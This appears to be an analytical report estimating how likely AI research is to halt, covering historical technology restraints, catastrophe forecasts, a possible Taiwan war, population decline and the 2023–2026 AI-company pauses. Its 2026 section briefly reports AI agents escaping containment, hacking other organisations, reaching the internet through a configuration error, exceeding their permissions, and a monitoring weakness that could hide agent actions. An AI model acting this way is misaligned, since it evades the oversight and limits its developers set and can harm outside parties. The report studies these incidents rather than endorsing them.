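In most of these cases, those who held back had little to gain by continuing, which makes the cases weaker precedents for AI. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could expect to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. By 2023 its researchers had studied nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

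Geoengineering has the largest estimated value of these cases. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might prevent $1–10 trillion of damage a year by mid-century at a cost of $1–10 billion a year. Yet AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* reports that until 2006 scientists published only one or two papers a year on the subject because of a taboo. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen then broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Opponents have still stopped small outdoor experiments. They argue that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, which is partly because researchers have been unable to test it.

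*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, argues that regulators tend to be cautious, even when delay is very expensive, because they get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. It also argues that limits on use slow development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them until around 1970, but after that there were fewer chances to learn.

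AI Impacts itself gives the main reason for doubt, which is that the benefits in all three cases would have gone largely to the public. A country that cooled the planet would share the gain with everyone else, and an electricity company cannot charge people for cleaner air. The total value might have been a trillion dollars, but no single decision-maker stood to gain more than a small fraction of it.

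### How AI compares

The ratings below are rough, and describe each technology at the time when people restricted it.

| Technology | Cost of pursuing it | Visibility | Military value | Private profit | Capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Low | Low | Possible | High, within a few years | Many laboratories |
| Human cloning | Low to moderate | Low until a birth | Very low | Low | Many laboratories |
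| Heritable genome editing | Low | Low until a birth | Low | Uncertain | Many laboratories |
| Supersonic airliners | Very high | Very high | Low | Low or negative | A few states and manufacturers |
| Nuclear power | Very high | Very high | Indirect | Uncertain | Dozens of countries |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Low | Disputed | None | Dozens of countries |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Buildings high, activity low | High | High, if forecasts are right | A few leaders, many followers |

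AI is most like nuclear power in its cost and its need for large sites. A government could probably find every data centre capable of training a frontier model. Finding out what the machines were doing would be harder, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. The concentrated supply of advanced chips and the small number of leading developers make control easier.

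Profit and military value make AI research harder to restrain. A company that builds a better model can sell it, so the incentive is much more direct than it was for geoengineering. A finished model is also easy to copy, unlike a reactor. AI Impacts adds that humanity can survive a few nuclear accidents, whereas one sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would not be enough.

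*We can prevent progress*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people slow technologies all the time through funding, costs and regulation, and that a large slowdown would often be enough. One commenter replied that none of its examples combined AI's difficulties, including the lack of scientific consensus on the danger, heavy economic costs and the need for fast global coordination. Another answered that consensus can develop, and that giving up a future product is easier than losing one people already use. Nobody was proposing to take away existing language models. The distinction is fair, but it weakens as investors commit more money to future models.

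The end of the Ming dynasty's treasure fleets illustrates the coordination problem, in which one country's decision to stop does not make others stop. China ended its ocean voyages in the early 1400s, and AI Impacts estimates that this delayed colonialism worldwide by about 50 years. European states then built overseas empires.

### What the record leaves out

Any list of such cases is a biased sample, because a technology that people abandoned before anyone knew what it could do leaves few traces and gives historians little reason to look for it. Permanent halts are therefore probably more common than the record suggests. The same bias affects the history of AI winters, which hardly anyone would study if the field had ended in 1974 instead of recovering.

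AI Impacts has the opposite bias, because its researchers searched for examples of restraint by brainstorming and asking others. Their cases show that restraint is possible, but not how often it happens. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists many candidates that the project had not investigated, including airships, nanotechnology and the AI winters.

It is also hard to tell whether a halt is permanent or temporary. In 2000 an observer could easily have concluded that American reactor construction had ended for good, but it later resumed. Supersonic passenger flight has been absent for 23 years, and it could return in the 2030s or never.

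AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) comes closer to a base rate. It covers eleven measures of performance, such as the land speed record and the efficiency of farm tractors, and identifies 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21. The periods of progress between them averaged 20 years. These figures imply that a plateau began about once in every 25 years of progress, or a chance of roughly 4% a year. The true average length of a plateau is probably more than 21 years, because several were still under way when the data ended.

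These numbers are rough because the researchers judged the plateaus by eye and did no statistical analysis. The causes of the plateaus ranged from physical limits to the Second World War. One measure can also stall while the wider field advances. For instance, the highest altitude people had reached had not increased since 1970, but spaceflight continued.

AI itself has had between one and three slumps in 70 years, depending on whether the reports of 1966 and 1973 count, which is a rate of 1.4–4.3% a year. All of them were temporary, but Laplace's rule, which Davidson used as a starting point for AI forecasts, would still give a 20% chance that a fourth would be permanent. That is probably too high, since AI now has far more users and sponsors than it did in 1987, but three recoveries are too few to justify a much lower number.

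The base rates are therefore good support for forecasting that AI will at some point lose funding for years while some work continues. They give much less support to a forecast of a lasting worldwide halt. It is hard to find a profitable, militarily useful technology that every capable country gave up for good. The closest case may be chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They were profitable, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, but manufacturers could sell substitutes and armies did not depend on them. Nuclear weapons are more useful to armies, and countries have limited them without giving them up. About ten countries have them, far fewer than could build them, and nobody has tested a bomb larger than the Soviet one of 1961, but no treaty has ended the research.

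Such a halt could still be possible without a precedent, since governments have rarely tried to stop a technology of this kind everywhere. AI Impacts notes that most of the global pauses it knows of have lasted about 50 years. A pause that long would matter a great deal to anyone who expects superintelligence in the 2030s, but it is weak evidence of whether people could keep a ban in force for centuries.

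## Wars, pandemics and long decline

In almost all the historical cases, the people who stopped could have carried on, because they still had their laboratories and factories. A large enough catastrophe could destroy such facilities or kill the people who run them. Forecasters have often estimated how likely such catastrophes are, but they have rarely asked how long one would stop AI research or whether anyone would resume it.

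### How likely forecasters think a catastrophe is

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at one in six. Like Bostrom, he counts unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. His figures for particular causes include 10% for AI, about 3.3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. He reached these figures by judgement after reviewing the evidence, without a formal model.

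The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams and tried to change each other's minds. Because answers about 2100 cannot be scored yet, the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' answers. Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts, warns that superforecasters may do well at this because they are a small group who often talk to one another.

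The table gives median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive. The totals for experts come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
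| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Much of the disagreement about the totals is about AI. Subtracting the AI figure from each total leaves a 7% chance of some other catastrophe for superforecasters and 8% for experts. This is only a rough guide, because medians do not subtract exactly and different experts answered different questions. Even if all of those other catastrophes ended research for good, 8% by 2100 would be a permanent-halt rate of about 0.1% a year, a tenth of the 1% in this report's earlier examples. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were more pessimistic, and their estimates for 2100 imply about a 15% chance that war or a pandemic derails transformative AGI.

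There is little evidence about which group to trust. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on them. Accuracy on those questions had no clear relation to people's beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so that July.

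Estimates for nuclear war are particularly unstable. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. But superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given a 1.8% chance to a nuclear catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. The larger catastrophe can't be more likely than the smaller one over the same period, and the extra years explain only part of the gap. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which eight skilled forecasters' estimates of the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London within a month differed by a factor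 of up to four million.

One reason is that forecasters have almost no base rate. Some tournament teams counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while others treated the Second World War as an exception and used a base rate of zero. They also disagreed about nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, and others doubted that even a global war would.

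### Why deaths are a poor measure of lost research

The questions in these surveys are about deaths because deaths are what people most want to prevent. But a disaster could damage AI research much more or much less than its death toll suggests. A war between India and Pakistan might kill tens of millions without hitting a leading chip factory. A war between the United States and China could cut off the supply of advanced chips while killing too few people to count as a catastrophe in any of these surveys.

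Extinction forecasts are even less informative, because a war could halt AI research without killing everyone. Tournament participants argued that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors because the great powers would aim mostly at the Northern Hemisphere. The leading AI developers, the most advanced chip factories and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, are all there.

Pandemics leave machines intact. In Bridget Williams's summary of the tournament's disease forecasts, teams most often put the historical chance of a disease killing over 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that a natural disease would kill over 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 0.8% chance that an engineered one would. They put the chance of extinction from either kind at 0.012%. The experts put it at about 1%, but only seven of them answered, and the organisers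 had recruited partly through groups concerned about human extinction.

More recent surveys cover much smaller epidemics. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast of 46 biology and biosecurity experts was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. An epidemic of that size would hardly interrupt AI research. Research continued through Covid-19, which the World Health Organization estimates caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, because AI researchers can work from home and data centres need few staff on site. In those years OpenAI released GPT-3 and DeepMind solved much of the problem of predicting protein structures. A far deadlier disease could also keep power-station operators and chip engineers away from work. Research would then stop for as long as the danger lasted, and perhaps for years if many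 specialists had died.

### A war over Taiwan

TSMC makes the leading AI processors of Nvidia, AMD and Google in Taiwan. A blockade could stop it from shipping chips and from importing the fuel, chemicals and spare parts its plants need. Invaders who captured the plants might not be able to use them, because ASML and TSMC can remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines, according to a 2024 Bloomberg report.

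Replacing the plants would take years. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, in peacetime and with experienced engineers from Taiwan and established suppliers. A wartime replacement might have more money and fewer permits to wait for, but many of those engineers could be trapped or dead. Processors also need advanced packaging, which joins them to their memory, and much of that capacity would have to be replaced too because it is in Taiwan. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's own foreign plants could make up part of the loss.

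Existing data centres outside the war zone would keep running unless someone attacked them or their power supply. If a company's computing capacity more than doubles each year, over half of it is less than a year old, so most of it would have years of use left. China would also still have chips from its own manufacturers, though these are less advanced.

Suppose the war stopped all growth in compute for four years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 81-fold instead of about 16,000-fold, and research would fall a little over two years behind. If better algorithms depend on a growing supply of chips for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the delay would be closer to four years. Rebuilding would lengthen either delay. None of this would come close to a permanent halt unless the war spread.

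Published forecasts of such a war differ widely. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030, or about 5% a year, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. In December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus of 1% for an invasion, blockade or attack in the following six months. That is about 2% a year for a broader set of events, though it is based on only 18 forecasts. A short-range forecast should also be lower than average when no invasion preparations are visible. American intelligence agencies concluded in March 2026 that China did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026).

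TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036* reports on a survey of nearly 450 specialists by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The share who expect China to try to take Taiwan by force has risen from 50% to 70% in two years. The 70% is easy to misread as the probability of an attack. If each specialist in that group put the chance at 55%, the typical estimate would be 55%. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) adds that 40% of respondents foresee another world war.

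### Wars that sped up computing

War can also accelerate research. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, built the electronic computer Colossus to help break German military ciphers. The first went into service in early 1944, and ten were working by the end of the war. The American army paid for ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer, because it needed tables for aiming artillery. ENIAC was finished only after the war, and its first major job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Peacetime sponsors would probably have taken longer to pay for either machine.

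The same war also destroyed computers. In 1943, bombs that hit Konrad Zuse's Berlin workshop destroyed the Z3, a programmable computer he had completed two years earlier. Britain and America could build their machines largely because their factories were still working and the radio industry already mass-produced electronic valves. A modern government at war might spend heavily on AI for the same reasons as in 1943, and it could take over existing data centres at once. But it couldn't buy large numbers of new processors if the factories that made them were gone. Secrecy might also slow the spread of discoveries, as it did when the British government kept Colossus secret until the 1970s.

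### If industrial civilisation were lost

A nuclear war followed by famine, or an extremely deadly pandemic, might destroy the industrial economy. Advanced chips would be among the last things survivors could make again. ASML's best chipmaking machines contain more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Each one fires a laser at tens of thousands of drops of molten tin every second to produce light, which extremely smooth mirrors then focus. Chip factories also need nearly pure silicon, specialised chemicals and a steady supply of electricity. Much of the knowledge exists only in the habits of experienced staff, and some of the rest is on hard drives that would fail within decades.

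The case for recovery is that survivors would start with far more than their ancestors did. They would have books, crops bred over thousands of years, and ruined cities full of refined metal. They would also know that computers are possible and roughly how they work. The first practical steam engines date from 1712 and the transistor from 1947, so a society that developed from one to the other at the original speed would take about 235 years. A society with textbooks might take far less time. Europe's population eventually recovered after the Black Death killed at least a third of it.

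However, the industrial revolution used coal and oil that people could reach with simple tools, and they have since burned much of it. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation, thinks that charcoal and water power could replace some of it, though with much more difficulty. The Black Death is also a poor test of recovery, because it left farms and workshops standing. A chip industry also needs many customers, because a single leading factory costs roughly $20 billion. A world of 50 million people could hardly afford one, even if it had kept the technical knowledge.

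These arguments make a delay of centuries more plausible than a permanent halt. Bostrom also doubts that humanity would survive a collapse but never recover. Nobody has seen a worldwide industrial society collapse, so there is little evidence for either outcome. Survivors who blamed AI for the disaster might also rebuild their other technology without resuming AI research.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

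Research could also fade without any disaster. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones considers what happens if birth rates stay too low to replace each generation. In his model, people produce ideas, and ideas make everyone more productive. If the population shrinks steadily towards zero, each generation adds less knowledge than the one before, and the total stock of knowledge levels off.

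A simplified version of the model shows why technology has a ceiling when the population shrinks. If *N* is the number of people and *A* is the level of technology, technology grows at a rate proportional to *N*/*A*^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the population falls at a rate η and technology initially grows at a rate *g*, its final level is (1 + β*g*/η)^(1/β) times its present one. With β at 3, *g* at 2% a year and η at 1% a year, the final level would be about 1.9 times the present one.

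If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year forever, all their future work adds up to 100 years of work at today's level. A research goal that needs 50 years of work at today's level would take about 69 years, and one that needs 90 would take about 230. A goal that needs more than 100 would never be reached. So a long decline is a much greater threat to uploading, which neuroscientists expect around 2125, than to AGI in the next few decades.

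Population decline is a distant threat to AI research. The United Nations expects the world's population to keep growing until the 2080s. If it then fell by 1% a year, it would take about 70 years to halve. Countries could offset the fall for a long time by training a larger share of their people as researchers.

Automated research would change the result, because in the model an idea has the same effect whether it comes from a person or a machine. If AI systems kept total research effort constant as the population shrank, technology would double in about 117 years and continue to improve without limit. If they increased research effort by 3% a year, technology would eventually grow by 1% a year. But AI would have to replace researchers and not just assist them, because a shrinking population would still limit progress if every discovery needed some work that only people could do. The danger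 is therefore that AI research stalls before it can automate itself, then declines along with the number of researchers.

### Disasters caused by AI

AI might cause a disaster long before anyone builds superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. Both groups gave even odds that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance by then. The causes they most often expected were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

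An event of that size would not physically stop research. The four largest technology companies are investing more than $700 billion this year. An attack that shut down several national power grids for months could stop it, but would be far more destructive than the event in the survey.

A disaster is more likely to stop research by prompting a ban, which could happen even if few people died. Radiation from the 2011 Fukushima accident killed very few people, but afterwards Japan shut down all its reactors and Germany decided to abandon nuclear power permanently. Japan has since restarted some reactors, and China kept building new ones. AI could follow the same pattern, with the strictest laws in the country that suffered the disaster.

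The reaction would depend on whom people blamed. If a company's own system had escaped its control, voters might want to stop anyone from training similar systems. If terrorists or a hostile state had used AI as a weapon, governments might conclude that they needed better AI to defend themselves, which could speed up research. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, but such rules could fall short of halting research.

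### Why the danger grows with progress

Several of these dangers would raise the halt rate as AI improves. The biology experts who put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% said it would rise to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by a single person and estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic could rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI allowed many more science students to make viruses as complex as influenza. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress was slow and 5% if it was rapid.

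AI progress could also make war more likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that states have often attacked rivals who seemed about to become much stronger. A government might fear that AI would soon let a rival find its missile submarines, which would make its nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent. AI capabilities are also harder to compare than missile stockpiles, so two governments could each believe they were ahead and expect to win. Taiwan's chip factories give the United States and China one more reason to fight over the island.

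Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a preventive attack would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous. Leaders might still take that risk if they could see a rival's systems rapidly improving themselves. A preventive attack would then be most likely just before research succeeded.

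Better AI could also reduce these risks by helping scientists design vaccines or helping inspectors monitor arms treaties. Fast progress also shortens the time that research spends at a dangerous stage. If that stage carries a 2% yearly risk of a permanent halt, the chance of a halt is about 10% over five years and about 33% over twenty. But both the optimists and the pessimists among the forecasters in the 2026 survey thought that fast progress was more dangerous because it leaves governments less time to adapt. If finishing the stage in five years raised the yearly risk to 8%, the chance of a halt would be about 34%, roughly the same as over twenty years at 2%.

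## Pauses and restrictions from 2023 to 2026

People can also choose to stop research before a disaster forces them to. Since 2023, campaigners have twice asked AI developers to stop, without success. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work. These pauses provide the first direct evidence of how long voluntary restraint lasts and how much it delays research.

### Two public appeals

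In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

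No leading company announced a pause and no government imposed one. Google kept developing its Gemini models. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Musk launched a new competitor, xAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He did not present this as a response to the letter, so it does not by itself show that the letter worked.

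The institute also organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Bengio signed this one too, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

The second appeal was more ambitious than the first, because the prohibition would have no end date. Violations were also harder to identify. Training a model larger than GPT-4 in mid-2023 plainly went against the first letter, but a company can train ever better models for years and still say that none of them is a superintelligence. Developers continued as before, and nobody could point to a training run that violated the prohibition.

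### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped this promise in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause unilaterally if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did so too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The criticism is fair as long as no law or agreement binds the rivals. But Anthropic later delayed work without waiting for anyone else. Losing the pledge left the company free to decide case by case whether to pause, and to resume whenever it liked.

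### What the companies stopped in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that the two companies were training or testing escaped from environments meant to contain them, and some broke into other organisations' computers. Several of the pauses in the table followed such incidents.

| When | Who stopped what | For how long | What continued | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic held back its Mythos model | About four months | Development | Narrowed Anthropic's lead, in its chief executive's view |
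| August 2026 | OpenAI paused one stage of training for its latest models | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Smaller training runs, tests and products | Anthropic said it did not need to slow down |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Other training and products | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
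| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | Work on less capable models | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date announced | Frontier training, once it resumed on 1 October | Google released new Gemini 4 models |
| November 2026–January 2027 | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and products | Google released Gemini 4 Neon |

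The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to a hacking incident in July and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The company stopped this training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. It began releasing Astra less than a week later. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says this was not a pause on all research, training or products.

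Researchers at OpenAI seem to have stayed busy. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. This suggests that plenty of other research can continue when the largest runs stop. Progress may still have slowed, because many small experiments may teach researchers less than one large run.

The monitoring that OpenAI added may have a more lasting effect than the two weeks. It uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If this overhead applied to all of OpenAI's compute, which it does not, the company would make up the loss in about seven weeks at the growth rate implied by Genewein and colleagues' estimates, about 3.75-fold a year. A permanent safety overhead of this size would therefore delay research once, by less than two months, without lowering its rate of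 growth.

OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. It began after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

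OpenAI alone decided that it was safe to continue, and it announced the resumption only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

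Withholding a finished model differs from pausing training because the developer can still use the model internally or learn from it when training the next one. On 28 September, while OpenAI's training pause was still in force, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Anthropic similarly delayed Mythos by four months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. The delay may have set Anthropic back without slowing the field at all.

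Anthropic responded to OpenAI's August pause by saying that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended some of its own work. The two statements are compatible because the suspension covered only outside cybersecurity evaluations and certain high-risk training environments. They also show how little outsiders know about which parts of a laboratory are operating.

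### Anthropic's delay and the proposals of 30 November

In September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which makes proposals for a law and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily.

Anthropic has moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, and will delay it further if the company is not satisfied by then with its security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. Dozens of technical staff have moved from improving models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. The company has also suspended general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

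UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) cites a note in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research has continued and will offset part of the delay. He still considers six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

The other new measure is a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a government agency extend that period.

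A waiting period of this kind sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, the length of one cycle of improvement. The maximum would be 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. The real numbers would be lower because training also takes time. The longer waits could seriously limit a runaway loop of self-improvement, but they would have little effect on companies that produce only a few frontier models a year. Older models could also keep helping with research during the wait.

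In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. He imagines that a self-improving series of models needs six more generations to reach dangerous abilities. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days, and waiting 90 days would add about a year and a half. He compares Amodei to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who offers to slow down slightly, and he wants companies to stop altogether.

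Amodei opposes a general halt to AI development, calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop it first, because AI has great benefits and because he believes people can build it safely. But he wants governments to be able to stop particular projects. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that under his plan regulators could block the release, internal use or training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He would also forbid companies to train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless their safety measures had improved to match. He prefers capability limits to a limit on computing power, and would let an agency set them.

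Such a law would in effect ban further frontier models if the agency set standards that nobody could meet, but easy standards might not slow companies at all. Amodei proposes no numbers, so nobody can yet say how much delay his law would cause.

A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They argue for limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

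Altman and Brockman propose requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, starting with the ability to monitor what a model is doing. They suggest setting the thresholds using perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

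Perplexity is an imperfect measure for this purpose. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Later training can also make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous, unless the other tests detected the change.

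Neither proposal is legally binding. OpenAI does not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. But if governments enforced a permanent limit below superintelligence, research could continue without interruption and still never produce it. A limit that rose every few years would only delay superintelligence.

### Self-interest and competition

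Critics have questioned the delay and the motives behind it. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training begin in January. Anthropic had also mentioned the delay in its share listing documents, filed on 26 October, as a postponement of "more than a month". By the time the shares were trading, the delay was being treated as evidence of responsibility.

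A false statement in those documents could have had legal consequences, and Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. It is less clear how much this hurt the company. Its shares closed almost 16% higher on 30 November, although funds that track a major share index had to buy them that day. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it had new models to sell.

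Outside evaluators with good access could verify a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give such evaluators access like that of employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this an excellent promise that the companies have only partly kept, because they also want to protect trade secrets. He also asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, but his other two objections still would.

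Another accusation is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its industry's rules for its own benefit. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, judging that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed in the danger. A year later someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually develops slowly and out of public view, whereas politicians are debating AI rules openly before a wary public.

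Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays a related objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He argues that established companies can afford the lawyers such rules require and could use the rules to keep others out. He also complains that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which would spare most start-ups but could still discourage any that want to compete there.

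A company that has paused, or intends to, has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pause as well, so self-interest and sincere fear can lead to the same proposal. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards are needed so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Whatever the companies' motives, this is good evidence that they think voluntary pauses put them at a disadvantage, and so will keep them short.

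Google did not join the pauses. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began. During both pauses, customers who wanted a newer model could get one from a competitor.

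### Governments and the public

President Trump opposes slowing AI down. He said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" the technology. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

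The United States and China agreed in the same month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on advanced AI. China's government calls the talks an AI dialogue, while the American government calls them a dialogue on superintelligence. The channel might prevent a misunderstanding, but neither country has promised to restrict its own research.

Existing laws do not limit the pace of development either. The European Union's AI Act, which Business Standard compares with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' dangers, test them against attack and report serious incidents. The two state laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of the three sets a maximum speed for self-improvement, though they could slow a company that found the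 required safety work difficult.

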